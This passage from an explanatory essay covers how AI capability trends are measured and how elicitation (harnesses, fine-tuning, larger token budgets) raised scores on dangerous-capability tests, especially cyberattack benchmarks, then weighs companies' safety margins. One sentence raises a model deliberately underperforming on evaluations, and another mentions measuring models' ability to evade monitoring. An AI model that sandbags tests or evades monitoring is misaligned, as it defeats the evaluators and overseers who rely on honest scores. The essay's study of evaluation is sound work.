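A real index has far more data than this, and overlapping scores limit which curves fit well. *General capability* considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, because most alternatives would show a similar broad trend. It objects more to the fact that people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. From 2024 they introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. The essay finds that the slopes of these newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and argues that the change in tests could make steady progress appear to speed up.

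METR's task suite from January 2026 could have the same fault. Its shortest tasks are single steps in software work, while most of the others require many steps in a row and so magnify small gains in accuracy per step. The break in METR's series comes at about the point where models move from the first kind of task to the second. If both breaks come from the tests, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. WeirdML, a single test with a shallower slope, shows no break. Both this theory and Epoch AI's explanation predict that result, so it can't distinguish between them. The essay calls its own case far from conclusive.

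Time horizons seem to avoid the problem, since an hour is a real unit. But Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in METR's earlier data is roughly an exponential function of ability on their scale:

$$h\approx e^{3.69\,C-4.58}$$

A steady gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 every year, so the same models show linear progress in units and exponential progress in hours. Treating hours as a literal measure of progress also leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice that of Opus 4.5, so the step between them would count as larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

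The most practical reply is that a trend can be useful even if its scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI's bent trends predicted later scores better than a straight line did, so they can help forecast benchmark results. "Twice as fast" then means that models move up this particular scale twice as quickly, not that they become twice as useful or intelligent in the same time.

### Pretraining loss and the sources of the gains

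A different measure avoids both benchmarks and harnesses. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text, before any reinforcement learning:

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend and proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on this measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's trend and an account of what loss leaves out. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.)

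oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists several of Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3. The index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1, nearly a year's progress at the pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, with almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of these gains must therefore have come after pretraining, from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning during the tests.

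Kaplan adds that developers can shift the loss figure by changing how they arrange training or format the test, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be riskier. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare trends but not levels. Kaplan would instead track several things together, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

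Ho and colleagues tried to separate the contributions of better algorithms and more computing power to the gains on their scale. They modelled ability as

$$C=k\ln F+b$$

where $F$ is training compute and $b$ is the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models they put $k$ at 0.168, and they found that $b$ rose by about 0.30 a year. That is just over half of the total gain of 0.55, and it means that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year. The rest would correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year.

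The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold. It also covers more than algorithms in the usual sense, because Ho and colleagues calculate $b$ as whatever training compute doesn't explain. Better harnesses therefore raise $b$, as better training methods do.

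## Tests for dangerous abilities: how scores rose after the first measurement

Before releasing a model, developers test it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. These tests can only establish a lower limit on what the model can do, because better elicitation might raise the score, but people tend to read a low score as an upper limit.

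Late elicitation delays a record on an ordinary leaderboard by months, but in a safety test it can mean that a company has already released a model with a dangerous ability without knowing it. If the company has published the weights, or somebody has stolen them, it can't take the ability back.

### Measuring elicitation in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared many ways of improving a model after its initial training. They sorted these "post-training enhancements" into five kinds:

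- tools, such as a calculator or web browser that the model learns to use
- prompting, such as adding solved examples
- scaffolding, meaning programs that organise the model's work and pass information between copies of it
- solution choice, in which the model produces many answers and a procedure picks one
- data, meaning more or better material for fine-tuning

Each enhancement came with its own benchmarks, so the scores weren't comparable. Davidson and colleagues therefore asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute $C'$ to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is

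$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C'}{C}$$

On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored higher with chain-of-thought prompting than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did with direct answers. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so their training compute was roughly proportional to their size. The prompt therefore had the same effect as multiplying training compute by at least about nine (540/62). The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored slightly lower with a chain of thought than with direct answers, so its multiplier was below one. The multiplier depends on both the technique and the model's size, and it may not carry over to larger models.

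Most of the enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and prompting needed no fine-tuning. The increase in running costs ranged from none to a hundredfold or more. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which few organisations could afford, but many could afford to enhance an existing model. Regulation that covers only large training runs would not cover these enhancements.

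The main weakness is that Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took their figures from published papers, and the researchers may have chosen benchmarks that made their own methods look better. Some comparisons also involved models that developers had trained inefficiently, which can exaggerate the gain. Gains from chain-of-thought prompting were smaller in data from newer models.

Converting gains into equivalent compute is also unreliable where extra compute barely helps. Davidson and colleagues extrapolated PaLM's slow improvement on MATH and estimated that Minerva's further training and voting were worth 1.2 million times more compute. They thought some of these extrapolations were implausibly high. The broad finding, that changes needing little compute can match a large increase in training, is much better supported than any single estimate. Davidson and colleagues also doubted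 that the gains from several enhancements would multiply, but had too little data to check.

### Two studies from 2024

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), published by Meta in April 2024, tested whether models could find and exploit faults in small artificial programs. The models did poorly, and the researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence in their present state. Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, ran some of the same tests with their own harness, Naptime. The top score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 5% to 100%.

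That twentyfold increase combines a better harness with more tries. Glazunov and Brand also reran the original method, so one can separate the two for GPT-4 Turbo:

| GPT-4 Turbo | Original method, one try | Original method, 20 tries | Naptime, one try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Memory corruption, corrected tests | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

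On buffer overflow, the harness alone added 69 points and the extra tries alone added 18. On memory corruption, each alone added 6 points, and Glazunov and Brand gained another 17 only by combining them. The extra tries are a real gain here because the harness could check each answer by running the program.

The measurement check also matters for the memory-corruption tests. Some had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended, and removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score with 20 tries in Naptime from 76% to 55%. Detecting crashes more reliably raised the original method's score on the corrected tests from 12% to 26%, with no change in the model or its prompt.

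Running GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, in Naptime raised its buffer overflow score with 20 tries only from 19% to 21%. This was partly because the prompt was unclear. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence stating the task, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to as high as 72%, and they expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve too. Backfilling scores for older models with a poor prompt can therefore make an ability look newer than it is.

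Meta's practical conclusion held up better than its scores, because even after the perfect score, Glazunov and Brand weren't persuaded that the models were very capable attackers. They thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter much in security researchers' daily work.

METR (2024) measured the effects of fine-tuning and harness improvements separately on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and a few security problems. In a basic harness, GPT-4 scored 5% before any fine-tuning and 30% after OpenAI's further training up to June 2023. That gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

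This suggests that testing a model before its developer has fine-tuned it can give badly misleading results, but that a harness adds less after competent fine-tuning. METR's 2026 comparison of harnesses on programming tasks also suggests this. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the untuned model, so the 25-point gain may be too large. The 8-point gain may be too small, because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks also weren't designed to measure dangerous abilities, and OpenAI may have done less to improve performance on those.

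### Larger budgets since late 2025

In that study, METR's agents stopped improving before using 500,000 tokens on a task. Newer models can use far more. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular found that models released since November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

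Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. To show why this matters for safety decisions, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget in this example doubles about 4.6 times, and each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern held, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

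Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average, so a run 25 times as long might cost $250. That may be too expensive for an evaluator who needs hundreds of runs but affordable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. Irregular suggests finding the budget with the lowest cost per success. This is a sensible way to estimate the cost of ordinary use, but a determined attacker could spend well beyond that budget.

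The benefit of a larger budget varies greatly between kinds of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks outside security:

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Larger budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
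| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software results are weak evidence about very large budgets, because neither budget doubled. HealthBench is more informative, because a 600-fold increase made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

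On AISI's security problems, by contrast, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues took these results from earlier runs in which the model was told whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it wasn't. Such feedback is unrealistic for an exam but more realistic in security, where it is often obvious whether an attempt has worked.

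A bigger token budget doesn't help every model with security tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found a negligible gain for one model on Cybench, a set of security problems. This fits AISI's results if that model was too weak to use the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A test with a small, fixed budget may therefore underestimate the newest models most and make progress look slower than it is.

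These token budgets can also be converted into equivalent amounts of training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at run time to match the same performance. At that rate, raising a budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens has the same effect as using about 8.5 times as much training compute. The ratio varies between tasks, and it stops applying once more tokens no longer help.

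AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two weeks of work on a harness that raised one model's success rate on security tasks by nearly 10 points. With the improved harness, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens as before to reach 25% success. The report is unclear about whether AISI measured the gain on the same tasks it had used to improve the harness, so the gain on new tasks might be smaller. AISI also warns that its tests may underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't use the largest possible budgets.

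AISI sometimes limits the token budget deliberately so that it can compare models over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gave every model 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks with the limit, and on all six without it. A fixed budget is right for measuring a trend, but a decision about release should be based on the highest score testers can get.

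AISI also tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before. This gain has a different cause from the others, since AISI attributes it to a later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved after more training). An evaluation of one checkpoint can therefore be out of date even while the model's name stays the same.

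A model might also underperform on purpose, in which case even a generous budget and a good harness could leave its score too low.

### How companies allow for later gains

Companies can allow for later gains by testing with strong elicitation, acting before a model reaches a dangerous level, and testing again. Their safety policies combine these measures in different ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts most weight on elicitation. Under the framework, testers should approximate the most a capable attacker could get from the model, using the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a lower limit on the model's abilities and says it will reassess its models as methods improve. The framework sets no numerical margin. When OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements,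 it confirmed that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

In August 2026 OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's critical level for security. Asking whether testers can rule out an ability, rather than whether they have demonstrated it, adds a safety margin without requiring anyone to state its size.

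Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under the existing safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It also called for a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

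Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, contents and external review. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, request external reviews. Putting a risk assessment in writing lets outsiders challenge it, as METR did when it found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

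Under the 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level it considers dangerous, so that it has warning if a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. It can lower the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up. In the original 2024 version, the company aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

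### How large the margin should be

There is no agreed method for setting the margin. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to build on the work of Davidson and colleagues to predict later gains for use in safety policies, but they acknowledged that their forecasts involved a lot of guesswork.

Measured gains show how hard the choice is. Counting 10% success as a pass leaves room for a later rise to 50%, which is 2.2 in log-odds. The table compares that margin with gains from several of the documented cases:

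| Change | Kind of change | Score before and after | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's improvements to its GPT-4 agent | Mostly harness | 30% to 38% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on public ARC-AGI-3 games | Harness | 13.3% to 38.3% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 | Fine-tuning | 5% to 30% | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra on semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | Harness | 62.7% to 98.6% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflow, one try | Harness | 2% to 71% | 4.8 |

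A margin of 2.2 would have covered the three smallest gains but not the other two. In AISI's example, a larger budget raises the score from 5% to 30%, which would use up nearly all of that margin. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's rule applied to individual tasks, while these are average scores. People also studied these cases because they expected a gain, so typical gains may be smaller. Repeated tries also use up some of the margin, since ten independent tries turn a 10% chance of success into 65%.

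A margin large enough to cover the gain on buffer overflow would require a developer to treat a model that scores 2% as if it might score 71%. Nearly any sign of an ability would then trigger the strictest precautions, including for many models that would never become dangerous.

Defenders of smaller margins can reply that developers test repeatedly, so each margin has to cover only the gains made before the next test. If better elicitation adds at most $g$ to a model's log-odds each month and tests are $T$ months apart, a margin of $gT$ is enough. With $g=0.5$ and tests every three months, the margin is 1.5.

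Repeat testing works well for steady improvement, but elicitation often improves in jumps. Glazunov and Brand published their results only two months after Meta's, so a developer testing every three months could have missed the change until the next round. Repeat testing limits how long a developer relies on a score that is too low, but not how large the error is. It limits that time only if the developer's testers learn of new methods about as soon as outsiders do.

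The developer must also be able to act on the new result. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can add safeguards or withdraw access. Davidson and colleagues suggest that monitoring how customers use a model could reduce the need for a margin, because the company could notice and block a dangerous enhancement. None of this works once other people have the weights, so the margin for a model with published weights has to cover every improvement that anyone finds for as long as people can run it.
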